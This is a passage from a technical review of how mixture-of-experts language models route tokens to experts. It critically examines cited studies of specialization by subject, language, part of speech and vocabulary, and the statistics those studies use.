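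A second test by Wang, Xu and colleagues partly answers this. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, grouped as European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other, where the last tokens should vary much more. Small committees appeared again, with one to four members and between 12 and 66 percent of the weight in the 14 layers they list, so a shared prompt ending cannot be the whole explanation. But of the 28 committee places in those layers, only eight went to experts from the same layer's exam-question committee, compared with about one expected by chance. The true overlap is probably larger, since some experts may have ranked near the top in both tests and narrowly missed one committee. Even so, the committee shared by all nine exam domains is largely different from the one shared by all four language groups.

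To find out what the committees do, Wang, Xu and colleagues looked at individual tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Words such as "the", "a", "in", "Which" and "Suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, whereas chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee controls reasoning and syntax, while the other experts hold specialist knowledge. The first result fits lexical specialization equally well, since each of those words is a fixed token type. The second is weak evidence because they counted an assignment as stable only if the token activated the expert repeatedly in at least three domains. A chemical symbol that occurs almost only in chemistry questions can hardly meet that condition, wherever the router sends it.

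Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39 percent to 12 percent when they did this in an early layer, 9 percent in a middle layer and 3 percent in a late one, and over a third of the questions received no answer. The committee clearly matters to the model, but the drop may follow from removing any heavily used experts. They acknowledge that they did not suppress equally heavily used experts outside the committee for comparison.

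### Languages

Counts by language show much stronger preferences than counts by subject. Xue and colleagues ran translated TED talks in 12 languages through the same model that had distributed Wikipedia and books similarly among its experts. Simplified and Traditional Chinese both showed a strong preference for experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean both showed a preference for expert 14. Because their tokenizer gives different languages mostly different token types, they then tested whether token type was the real cause.

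Their caution applies to any comparison of languages with different scripts, because the token type alone is nearly enough to identify the language. Languages that share an alphabet and many word pieces, such as Spanish and Italian, would be a harder test.

Chen and colleagues used the reading-comprehension benchmark Belebele, which has the same 900 items in every language, to measure routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each language $s$ they computed the routing entropy $H_l^{(s)}$ in every layer $l$ and averaged it over the $L = 48$ layers:

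$$\bar{H}^{(s)} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} H_l^{(s)}$$

With 8 of 128 experts active, a layer's routing entropy for a language lies between 3 and 7 bits. Chen and colleagues found that this entropy stays fairly stable through the early and middle layers and then falls toward the top of the network. Averaging over layers hides the drop. A language with an entropy of 6.5 bits in 40 layers and 4 bits in the last eight averages 6.08 bits, the same as a language with 6.08 bits in every layer. Yet the router concentrates only the first language on a few experts in the layers before the output.

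They also compared how often each expert was active for two languages and found that routing was most similar in the middle layers and least similar in the early and late ones. They then counted experts that were "exclusive" to one language, meaning that the expert was among the 15 most used for that language and that the language supplied more than 40 percent of the expert's use when all ten languages in the set counted equally. These experts were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle.

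The number of exclusive experts depends on which languages are in the set. Bengali was the only one of the ten languages written in its script, so an expert that received all text in that script would count as exclusive to Bengali. If the set also contained Assamese, which uses nearly the same letters, each language would supply half of the expert's use, and the expert would count as exclusive to both. With a third such language, each share would fall to a third and the expert would become "shared", though the model had not changed. Script is not the only influence, since Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and also relied heavily on exclusive experts. Chen and colleagues rank the languages inconsistently, with English and Chinese having the most exclusive experts in the main text and the languages with little training data having the most in the appendix.

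In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how models route translations, a method that benefits from differences in script. They ran the same sentences in English and 12 other languages, taken from the translation dataset FLORES-200, through four models. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens and compared this average with that of the English version. They used an adjusted Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and at most 1. The adjustment accounts for routers growing more confident in later layers, which would otherwise distort comparisons between layers.

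The divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and much lower in between. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed the pattern only for languages it could partly process, such as French and Chinese. In Phi-3.5-MoE, the pattern appeared only when the first two layers were excluded, because the first layer activated the same few experts for every language.

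When two languages are routed differently, the difference may be due entirely to their token types. Similar routing is more informative, because a sentence and its translation into another script share almost no token types. A router that assigned token types to experts at random, like the hash layers of Roller and colleagues, would not be expected to route the two versions similarly. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that something other than the words, perhaps meaning, determines routing in the middle layers.

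One comparison separates language from script. The divergence between Standard Arabic and Arabic written in Latin letters was much lower than between unrelated languages, even in the middle layers. A router that used only the token type could produce this result only if it had learned to send both spellings to the same experts.

The middle-layer agreement has other possible explanations. If experts sort tokens by part of speech, two translations will use similar experts merely because they contain similar proportions of nouns and verbs. Averaging over a sentence also removes token order and most of the detail. Comparing each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence would show how much of the agreement depends on meaning.

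Bandarkar and colleagues found that a language's routing agreement with English tracks how well the model understands that language. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English and accuracy on Belebele was between −0.80 and −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. Routing for text in Bambara, a West African language on which all four models score close to chance, stayed far from English throughout. These results make it less likely that sentence grammar alone explains the agreement, though related languages also tend to be routed alike and to have similar amounts of training data.

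### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais used 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) from OntoNotes, a corpus in which linguists have marked the part of speech of each word. For each part-of-speech tag in each layer of six models, they computed the share of the tag's tokens that went to the $k$ experts receiving the most of them. They averaged this share over layers and 13 tags and compared it with the share that $k$ experts would receive if tokens were spread evenly across all experts.

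| Model | Experts used per token | Share handled by the top $k$ | Share under even use | Accuracy of tag prediction from the routing path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

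All six models are far above the level for even use, but their ranking depends on how each model's share is compared with that level. Antoine and colleagues subtract the level from the share, which puts OLMoE first with 36.3 points. Dividing instead puts Qwen1.5-MoE first at 5.8 times the level, compared with 3.9 for OLMoE and 2.0 for Mixtral.

Even use is also the wrong baseline for measuring specialization because experts that are used heavily for every tag raise the score, a weakness it shares with routing entropy. A committee like the one Wang, Xu and colleagues describe would consist of such experts. OLMoE has the largest difference from even use and the lowest accuracy in the last column, as we would expect if such experts contributed to its score.

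A second statistic from Antoine and colleagues avoids the problem by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mix of tags an expert receives and the mix in the whole corpus. It is 0 for an expert that receives every tag in proportion to its share of the corpus. Averaged over experts and layers, it was lowest for DBRX at 0.21 and highest for Qwen1.5-MoE at 0.73, with OLMoE at 0.53. Weighting each expert by its number of tokens would make the average equal the mutual information between expert and tag. Antoine and colleagues weighted all experts equally, so an expert that received a few unusual tokens counted as much as one that received many tokens.

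Some experts prefer certain part-of-speech tags, but that could be a preference for certain words. The strongest result for Phi-3.5-MoE is a layer in which two of 16 experts handled 84.5 percent of punctuation, compared with peaks of about 61 percent for nouns and 62 percent for verbs. Punctuation consists of a few very common token types, most of which always take the same tag.

The prediction test in the last column addresses this more directly. For each token, Antoine and colleagues listed the experts the router chose in every layer and trained a small neural network to predict the tag from this routing path. The network was right 75 to 89 percent of the time. Guessing the most common tag for each word form was right 91 percent of the time, which beat the network for every model. All six results are therefore compatible with a router that recognizes only words. Antoine and colleagues consider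 prediction from the path a harder task, because the path contains no explicit information about the word.

However, a path can carry a lot of implicit information about the word. Mixtral can choose among 28 pairs of experts at each of 32 layers, which allows far more paths than there are token types. In three of the models, removing the early layers from the path reduced accuracy more than removing the late ones. Lexical routing would produce this result, since hidden states are closest to the bare token type in early layers, but so would early processing of grammar.

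Antoine and colleagues also split the data into training and test sets by token, so two pieces of one word, with the same tag, could end up in different sets. This may have raised the accuracy somewhat. A better test for syntactic specialization would use only words with more than one possible tag, such as "return" or "light", and check whether the path predicts the tag more accurately than guessing each word's most common tag.

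### Why one model can get different answers

Some of these results are compatible because each set of labels groups words differently. Suppose that an expert receives every determiner, such as "the" and "a", and nothing else, and that determiners make up a tenth of all text. If they are about equally common in every subject, the expert has a lift close to 1 for mathematics, law and medicine, and looks general. Its lift for the tag "determiner" is 10, the highest possible. The expert could therefore belong to a Standing Committee in a count by subject and be a specialist in a count by part of speech. In a count by language it would also look specialized, because "the" is an English word.

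The highest possible lift also depends on how common a label is, since the lift for a label that makes up a share $P(d)$ of the sample cannot exceed $1/P(d)$. In the web texts of Wang, Xu and colleagues, the European group supplied 400 of 1,000 texts and the Middle Eastern group, which was only Arabic, supplied 100. If texts were equally long, the highest lift would be 2.5 for the European group and 10 for the Middle Eastern group. An expert that received only European-language tokens would thus have a lower lift than one that drew only a third of its tokens from Arabic. The number of labels also affects the rule that a committee member must be on more than 80 percent of the lists, which allows one miss with nine domains but none with four.

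The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion. Bandarkar and colleagues repeated their comparison in English, replacing the other languages with medical instructions and mathematical word problems and using the general FLORES sentences as the baseline. Divergence was highest in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages, though the differences were smaller. A study of only the last layer, like Chen and colleagues' comparison of language families, will therefore find strong separation by language and miss the layers where subjects differ most. Averaging over all layers mixes the two patterns.

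### Whether any domain experts exist

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, examined ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that such experts do exist. They used this finding to build a method for steering models by domain, and report that it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. Their conclusion need not conflict with the even counts of Xue and colleagues or Lasy and colleagues, because an average over experts can be close to even while a few experts are highly selective.

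For each expert, Bandarkar and colleagues took the share of tokens for which it was active in mathematical or medical text and subtracted the share in the FLORES sentences. The difference was near zero or slightly negative for most experts, and large and positive for a small percentage. For a later experiment, they selected 22 of the 3,584 experts in layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3-30B-A3B as mathematics experts. In all four models, no expert whose share rose by 30 percentage points or more for mathematics or medicine had a rise that large for another language.

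This is better evidence for specialized experts than an average would be, but the two collections differ in vocabulary and format as well as in subject. Mathematical word problems contain more numerals than the FLORES sentences and come with instructions. A few experts that respond to digits would therefore look like mathematics experts in this count. Repeating the count on only the words that occur in both collections would show how many of the 22 still qualify.

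## Counting which words an expert receives and which it promotes

At first, researchers studied which words an expert prefers by reading lists of the tokens that the router sent to it. Later they measured what share of a word's occurrences goes to one expert, and how much the words an expert receives differ from those received by the rest of its layer. Some of these measurements also cover the words that an expert promotes, meaning those that its output makes more likely as the next token.

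### Lists of tokens

Shazeer and colleagues published lists for three of the 2,048 experts in one layer of an English-to-French translation model. For each expert, they sorted the tokens of a training batch by gate value, the weight that the router gives the expert, and printed ten from the top with the surrounding words. They concluded that the experts had become highly specialized by syntax, semantics or both. One list is for an expert that handles "a" in phrases such as "plays a central". Another contains "researchers", "innovation" and "scientist", and the third contains "rapidly", "swift", "fast" and "Quick".

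The list about speed is better evidence that an expert responds to a concept than the repeated "a" is, because several of its token types share a meaning. But a router that had memorized those types would produce the same entries. If the router sent the "fast" in "monks broke their fast" to a different expert, that could show that it routes by meaning rather than by memorized types. The list also includes "static", "volatile" and "recurrent", so its theme may be broader than speed, or it may have no single theme.

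*ST-MoE* (2022) describes a similar inspection of a model with an encoder, which reads a text, and a decoder, which writes one. In training, placeholder tokens replaced stretches of the input, and the decoder had to supply the missing words. The encoder and the decoder each had six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts, and the researchers examined the tokens each expert received from one batch. Every encoder layer had at least one expert that received mainly placeholders. Other encoder experts received mainly punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names or numbers. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these cases from many others with no clear pattern. Even the picked lists include words that don't fit, such as "her", "know" and "mama" alongside "dark", "upper", "blue" and "yellow" in the list headed "visual descriptions".

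*ST-MoE* also reports the routing entropy of placeholder tokens, using natural logarithms. It was 2.2 in the first encoder layer and 1.2 in the last, which is the entropy of about three equally used experts. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, close to the maximum of 3.5 for 32 experts, and the researchers saw no meaningful specialization there. They suspect that load balancing is part of the reason. The model balanced its load within groups of tokens, and decoder groups were smaller than encoder groups (456 tokens compared with 2,048) and contained a larger share of placeholders, so the router had less variety to sort within each group. The encoder's placeholder experts are clearly specialized, but placeholders are a small set of token types with no subject, so this specialization need not involve any concept.

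The researchers also inspected a multilingual version of the model and found no encoder expert that preferred one language. Xue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found strong language preferences in their counts. Load balancing may again explain the difference, because a group usually held only two to four texts, much like the small batches in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. One expert's list combined the English "for" with the French "pour" and with Chinese and Japanese function words. This suggests syntactic specialization, since no single token type can explain such a list, but the list also contains "https" twice.

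### How much of a word's use goes to one expert

Common words dominate such lists, because "the" makes up a large part of almost any sample of tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided this in their analysis of OLMoE by asking what share of a word's occurrences goes to each expert. They call this vocabulary specialization:

$$\text{vocabulary specialization}(E_i, x) = \frac{N_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

Here $N_x$ is the number of occurrences of token type $x$ in the sample, and $N_{x,E_i}$ is the number that went to expert $i$. In the results below, each token is counted only for the expert with the highest router probability. The shares of one token type therefore add up to 100 percent over the 64 experts, and each would be 1.6 percent if routing were even. If $x$ is the next token instead of the current one, the same formula gives how often expert $i$ was the router's first choice just before the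 model predicted $x$. The examples come from layer 7, measured on a sample of web text.

| Expert | Tokens received, with the expert's share of their occurrences | Tokens predicted next, with the expert's share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "God" 90%, "Quran" 80%, "Lord" 76% | "Him" 94%, "prince" 80%, "Jesus" 69% |
| 3 | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78%, "father" 72%, "husband" 70% | "mother" 35%, "girl" 28%, "married" 27% |
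| 58 | opening brackets, 86% to 100% | "such" 100%, "see" 95%, "including" 88% |
| 4 | "sq" 89%, "YR" 63%, "PCR" 46%, "median" 41% | "GHz" 71%, "pixels" 56%, "cm" 46% |
| 23 | "Therefore" 55%, "So" 46%, "But" 38% | "Republican" 50%, "Democratic" 40%, "according" 39% |

If the router in this layer used only the token type, it would send every occurrence of a type to the same expert, and each share would be 0 or 100 percent. The share for "father" is 72 percent, so a different expert ranked first in the other 28 percent of cases. The router therefore uses more than the word, but the shares are not enough to tell whether it also uses meaning, grammar or position.

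Shares close to 100 percent are less reliable than they look. Muennighoff and colleagues left out token types with fewer than ten occurrences, but ten is still a small sample. An expert whose true share of a word is 80 percent will receive all ten occurrences about 11 percent of the time. The table lists each expert's highest shares out of thousands of token types, so some entries are probably there by luck.

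A high share, like a high lift, does not mean that the word makes up much of what the expert processes. If religious words were 0.1 percent of web text (an invented figure) and expert 7 were the first choice for all of them, they would make up only about 6 percent of the tokens for which it ranks first, assuming first choices were spread evenly across experts.

Expert 27 was the most specialized in this layer, at about 90 percent. It received many tokens outside the Latin alphabet, such as Cyrillic and Devanagari letters, which a router can recognize from the token type alone. Experts 23 and 48 both received connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore". They were often active together, with a co-activation of 60 percent, so this theme may belong to the pair more than to either expert.

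Vocabulary specialization was higher in later layers, where routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. Muennighoff and colleagues expected this, since the model is less certain about the next token in early layers.

The test that holds the current word constant is harder to interpret when routing depends on the predicted token. After "the", a model may expect "dose" in a medical text and "defendant" in a court judgment. A router that used only the expected word could send the two occurrences of "the" to different experts, and the conditional mutual information $I(E;D \mid V)$ would be above 0. This would correctly indicate that the router uses context, but the expert might still depend on one particular word rather than a concept. Researchers could check this by also conditioning on the predicted token.

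Muennighoff and colleagues also measured how often each expert was among the eight active ones for text from different sources, where even use would be 12.5 percent. For specialized sources, many of OLMoE's experts were active much more or less often than this. One expert in the first layer was active for nearly all tokens from scientific papers. In layer 7, scientific papers and program code often shared the same favoured experts, including expert 4, which had high shares of measurement terms. Expert 3, which had family words, was among the three most active for books. They conclude that specialization by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked, because each domain has its own distribution of words. The domain preferences are therefore compatible with a router that sorts by word. This explanation is especially plausible for the first-layer expert, because hidden states there are closest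 to the bare token type.

Mixtral, by contrast, used its experts almost evenly for every source, and its vocabulary specialization was weaker than OLMoE's. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's developers built its experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model. If so, its experts started out identical, which may have limited how far they could specialize.

### A score over clusters of the vocabulary

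Counting each token type separately treats "father" and "dad" as unrelated, so Herbst and colleagues grouped token types before counting. They clustered the vectors of the output embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token type. The model scores each token type as the next token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state. For the clustering they used k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. They did this for 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters and then ran a million tokens through the model. Below, $K$ is the number of clusters and $k$ is the number of active experts.

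For each expert $i$, let $P_i(c)$ be the share of its tokens that belong to cluster $c$. The layer's base rate is the average of these shares over all $N$ experts in the layer:

$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j(c)$$

The expert's specialization score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own shares and the base rate:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M(c) = \frac{P_i(c)+Q(c)}{2}$$

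The score is the mutual information, in bits, between a cluster and a fair coin toss that decides whether the cluster is drawn from the expert's shares or from the base rate. It is 0 if the expert's shares match the base rate and approaches 1 if the expert receives only clusters that no other expert in the layer receives.

For example, if two clusters each have a base rate of half, an expert that draws 90 percent of its tokens from the first scores 0.15. An expert that draws half of its tokens from clusters no other expert receives, and otherwise matches the base rate, scores about 0.31. With a share of 30 percent instead of half, it scores about 0.17, and with 60 percent, about 0.40.

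Small samples inflate this score, as they do conditional mutual information. Herbst and colleagues corrected for this by simulating, for each expert, a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from the base rate, and subtracting its expected score. The correction is smaller for experts that receive more tokens. With an even load, an expert in OLMoE would receive about 125,000 of the million tokens, and chance would add only about 0.007 to its score at $K = 5{,}000$.

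Even after this correction, the base rate gives every expert equal weight, regardless of how many tokens each receives, so it can differ from the make-up of the text. An expert that received a representative sample of the text could therefore score above 0.

Herbst and colleagues computed the score for both the router's decision and the expert's output. Routing specialization uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert. Functional specialization uses the tokens that the expert promotes, which they identified with the logit lens. The logit lens multiplies the expert's output by the output embedding matrix, as if that output were the final hidden state, and lists the token types with the highest logits. It is unreliable in early layers, where outputs are far from a prediction, so they relied on routing specialization there.

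In OLMoE, routing specialization rose early in the network and again, more strongly, in the middle layers. Functional specialization rose sharply in the late layers, though part of this rise may reflect the logit lens becoming more accurate.

Like vocabulary concentration, routing specialization depends only on which token types an expert receives, so a high score suggests lexical or syntactic specialization more than specialization in a concept.

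### Three experts in OLMoE

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model write a short label for each expert, based on passages in which the expert's output was large. They then studied three OLMoE experts in more detail.

| Clusters ($K$) | Layer 9, expert 60: routing | functional | Layer 15, expert 17: routing | functional | Layer 14, expert 59: routing | functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
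| 10 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.122 | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 |
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.091 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.097 | 0.332 |
| 5,000 | 0.176 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 |

Expert 60 in layer 9 responds most strongly to fragments of non-Western names, such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and promotes fragments that look similar, such as "ahi" after "iy". Its label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", suggests a conceptual expert, but Herbst and colleagues conclude that it detects recurring spellings rather than meaning. One of their example passages is a disclaimer for the website GuruFocus.com, which contains the fragment "uru" but does not name a person or a place.

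The label still passed an automatic check, in which a second language model used it to tell the expert's passages from those of other experts and scored 0.88 out of 1. The check could hardly separate the two explanations, because these spellings mostly occur in names that fit the label. Better tests would use Korean surnames that are also English words, such as Park and Song, or the same fragments in brand names.

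This expert's routing scores are among the highest in the model, so here a high score coincided with lexical specialization. Its best score, 0.186, is about what an expert would get if a third of its tokens came from clusters that no other expert receives. This expert may therefore also receive many ordinary tokens.

Expert 17 in layer 15, the last layer, has almost the opposite profile. It is active in formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which every opened brace must be closed. The router sends it variables, formatting commands and punctuation, and the expert promotes closing braces. Its routing score is close to 0 at every cluster size, while its functional score reaches 0.349. A researcher who looked only at the tokens it receives would probably call it a generalist.

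Expert 59 in layer 14 is labelled as covering the rules and character classes of role-playing games. Most of the tokens it receives are connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", but it promotes terms from the games, such as "dungeon" after "go into" or further character classes in a list. Connecting words occur in every kind of text, so they cannot alone explain why the expert promotes these terms. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence of an expert that responds to a subject rather than to particular words.

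Herbst and colleagues find it remarkable that a whole expert is dedicated to role-playing games, but their evidence does not show that it is. Text about such games, like code, is too small a part of general text to fill an expert that receives an even share of tokens. Unless expert 59 is rarely used, most of its tokens must therefore come from other text. The same applies to expert 17 and LaTeX formulas. The passages behind the labels, like lists sorted by gate value, may show only a small part of what an expert processes. A low routing score would also be expected of an expert that mostly receives ordinary text.

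Expert 59's functional score of 0.417 suggests that it promotes unusual words across much of the text it receives, but the score doesn't show whether the unusual words it promotes in ordinary text are game terms. The score also counts the top tokens for every output, even if the output is too small to affect the prediction. Computing the score separately for text about games and for all other text, and weighting each output by its size, would show how far expert 59 is dedicated to games.

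### Whether a rise with more clusters reveals narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues compare scores at different cluster sizes to test whether experts specialize in broad domains or in single tokens. They reason that broad specialists would already score high at $K = 10$, but in the late layers of OLMoE, functional scores are far higher at $K = 5{,}000$ than at small $K$. They conclude that late experts are mostly specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets, rather than broad domain experts or simple token processors. In their own analysis, however, Expert 60 looks much like a token processor.

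One objection to this inference, which Herbst and colleagues do not raise, follows from the definition of the score and not from any experiment. The score is a form of mutual information, so merging clusters can lower it but never raise it, as in the earlier example where four topics were merged into "medicine" and "law".

Scores therefore tend to rise with $K$ for any kind of expert. They can sometimes fall, because the 5,000 k-means clusters are not subdivisions of the 1,000, and because the correction for chance is larger at high $K$. Either could explain why the routing score of expert 60 falls slightly, from 0.186 to 0.176.

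A large rise shows that an expert receives disproportionately more of some small clusters than of others within the same large cluster, but not that the favored clusters have anything in common. If one of ten clusters were biology, and an expert received more biology than other experts but in the usual mix of topics, dividing biology into bees, cells and so on would add nothing to its score.

A layer that assigns token types to experts at random, like the simplest hash layer of Roller and colleagues, illustrates the problem. Suppose there are 50,000 equally common token types, 64 experts and clusters of equal size. At $K = 10$, every expert receives nearly the same mix, and its score is about 0.002. At $K = 5{,}000$, each cluster has only ten token types, so an expert receives nothing from about 85 percent of the clusters, and its score is about 0.69. The score rises far more steeply than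 that of any expert in the table, even though the expert has no task. The random-expert correction would not remove this rise, because it simulates random draws of tokens, not a random choice of token types. The same arithmetic applies to the functional score if an expert promotes an arbitrary set of words.

The clusters also pose a problem because they mix spelling, grammar and topic. Herbst and colleagues expect small $K$ to capture broad topics such as biology. But their example cluster for $K = 10$ contains word stems, the one for $K = 50$ contains three-digit numbers, and the one for $K = 100$ contains word pieces in capital letters. Topics appear only in their examples for larger $K$, such as economic terms at $K = 1{,}000$ and bees at $K = 5{,}000$. A broad biology expert could score low at $K = 10$ just because no cluster matches biology. Expert 60, which detects spellings, already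 has 64 percent of its final routing score at $K = 10$, as we would expect if the coarse clusters largely follow the form of words.

A normalized score could settle the question. Researchers could merge the 5,000 clusters step by step into nested groupings and divide each grouping's score by the score computed on individual token types, which no clustering can exceed. The ratio would measure how much of an expert's preference for particular words each grouping captures. It would still rise with $K$, so they would also need the ratio for shuffled clusters, in which token types of similar frequency are swapped at random.

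An expert that promotes arbitrary words would follow the shuffled curve. A narrow specialist's curve would rise clearly above the shuffled one once the clusters were fine enough to isolate the specialist's words. A broad specialist's curve would be above it from the start if one of the coarse clusters matched the specialist's subject, but researchers would probably have to group words by topic themselves, instead of using k-means, to get such a cluster.

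## Experiments that hold the word or the context fixed

In ordinary text, words and subjects vary together, so their effects are hard to separate by counting. An experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed. One design keeps the word and changes its sense, for example by using "bank" in a sentence about a river and in another about a loan. The other keeps the rest of the sentence and changes the word, so that "she called the doctor" becomes "she called the physician" or "she called the plumber". In both designs, the experimenter measures how much the sets of experts the router picks for the word overlap between the two sentences.

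Neither design is enough alone, as the results expected from four imaginary routers show.

| Basis of the router's choice | Does overlap fall when the sense changes? | Is overlap higher for a similar substitute than for an unrelated one? |
|---|---|---|
| Token type, with types assigned to experts at random | No | No |
| Token type, with similar words assigned to the same experts | No | Yes |
| Previous word only | Yes, if the previous word differs with the sense | No |
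| Concept | Yes | Yes |

A router could plausibly assign similar words to the same expert. In OpenMoE, Xue and colleagues found "have", "has" and "had" among the ten most frequent token types of one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" among those of another. A router that relied on such an assignment and the previous word could pass both tests without responding to any concept.

### One token type in many contexts

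Xue and colleagues took a few token types that occur in very different words and sentences, and plotted the share of each type's occurrences that went to each of the 32 experts. For example, "ed" ends both "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another". Each type went mostly to the same few experts. They called this pattern context-independent specialization and concluded that the router routes tokens simply by their identity.

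To check that the chosen types were not exceptions, they computed the standard deviation of the 32 shares for every type with more than 128 occurrences. The standard deviation is 0 when a type goes equally often to every expert, and it rises as a few experts receive more of the type. It was higher for token types than for positions in the text. The token charts, like the domain charts, show the third layer that has experts. OpenMoE models have experts only in every fourth or sixth layer, so this is not an early layer of the model.

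The pattern also appeared early in training and stayed. Checkpoints saved 200 billion tokens apart routed "ed" and "an" almost identically, although the developers had in between cut the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective. Xue and colleagues suggest that an expert becomes the best one for a token type it usually receives, so sending the token elsewhere raises the prediction error. They also propose removing the learned router after the first phase of training.

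However, "mostly to the same few experts" is weaker than "independent of context". Let $E_1$ be the router's first choice for a token and $V$ the token type. The entropy of the first choice splits into two parts:

$$H(E_1) = I(E_1;V) + H(E_1 \mid V)$$

The token type explains the first part. If the router adds no random noise, the text up to and including the token determines which expert it chooses, so the second part is entirely due to context, including position. Suppose a layer uses 32 experts equally, which gives 5 bits, and each token type goes to one expert 80 percent of the time and otherwise to one of four others with equal probability. The second part is then 1.12 bits, or 22 percent of the total. Charts for this invented layer would show strong specialization by token type, even though context would send one occurrence in five to a different expert. "Ed" is also a lenient test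 because it marks a past tense or participle in most of its uses, so an expert that followed grammar would treat it much as one that followed spelling would.

Xue and colleagues saw the same specialization by token type in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, they suspect that Mixtral's developers started from a dense model. They add that such a model has already learned to represent meaning before it gets a router.

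### Words with two senses

*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) holds the word fixed and varies its sense, using about 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words in Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, with either the same sense or different senses. The paper compares two sizes of Mixtral, which use two of eight experts per token, with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses eight of 256 experts per token plus one that processes every token.

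Each prompt asked the model to define the target word as used in a sentence, then began the model's reasoning with a fixed sentence ending in that word. The word's final occurrence therefore follows the same wording in every prompt. If the measurement was taken there, as the design implies, a router that used only the previous word could not pass the test.

They counted the experts that the two sentences of a pair had in common and adjusted the count for chance:

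$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

Two random sets of $k$ experts out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ experts on average, which is 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1. After adjusting for this chance overlap, a Mixtral pair that shares one of its two experts scores 0.33, and a DeepSeek-R1 pair that shares four of eight scores 0.48. The adjustment assumes that all experts are used equally often. If some were used more than others, both same-sense and different-sense pairs would score higher, so the gap between their scores is more informative than either score alone.

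Olson and colleagues plotted the scores by layer. In every model, overlap averaged over all layers was lower for different senses than for the same sense (p < 0.001). The gap was widest in the intermediate layers and grew with model size, and they concluded that semantic specialization emerges at scale.

This result is hard to reconcile with routing by token type alone, since the word is the same in both sentences. The claim about scale is weaker because it rests on three models, and DeepSeek-R1 differs from Mixtral in more than size. Olson and colleagues name the number of experts and the training method as possible causes. If Mixtral's experts began as copies of one network, its small gap may also mean that they specialize little in anything, rather than that they specialize in words. The p-value indicates that the gap is unlikely to be chance but does not measure its size.

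A second worry is that two sentences using "bank" in its financial sense probably resemble each other more than a financial sentence and a river sentence do. The router may then respond to the general subject of the text instead of the sense of the target word. Measuring overlap at another word of the fixed sentence, such as "meaning", would help check this. If the gap were equally large there, it would not depend on the target word.

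The published version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), adds an experiment that keeps the context fixed and replaces the target word with similar or dissimilar words. Olson and colleagues report clear and statistically significant evidence of semantic routing from both this experiment and the word-sense one. The substitution test alone could not rule out a router that looks up each word in a table and sends similar words to the same experts, so the word-sense test is stronger evidence.

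Single examples show larger effects but have fewer controls. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" in a model with 8,192 experts. The sets of experts selected for the two uses had a Jaccard similarity of 14.3 percent at each of the first two routing steps and 33.3 percent at the third. The paper concludes that routing is "genuinely semantic", but it compares only one pair of phrases, and the words before "bank" also differ, so two phrases about financial banks might overlap just as little.

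### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang and colleagues repeated their "apple" test with a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context, and the overlap between contexts again fell from the first layer to later ones. They attribute the contrary finding in OpenMoE to insufficient training. This is possible but doubtful, because Xue and colleagues also saw the OpenMoE pattern in DeepSeekMoE, which was trained on about twice as much text, and saw no change between OpenMoE's checkpoints.

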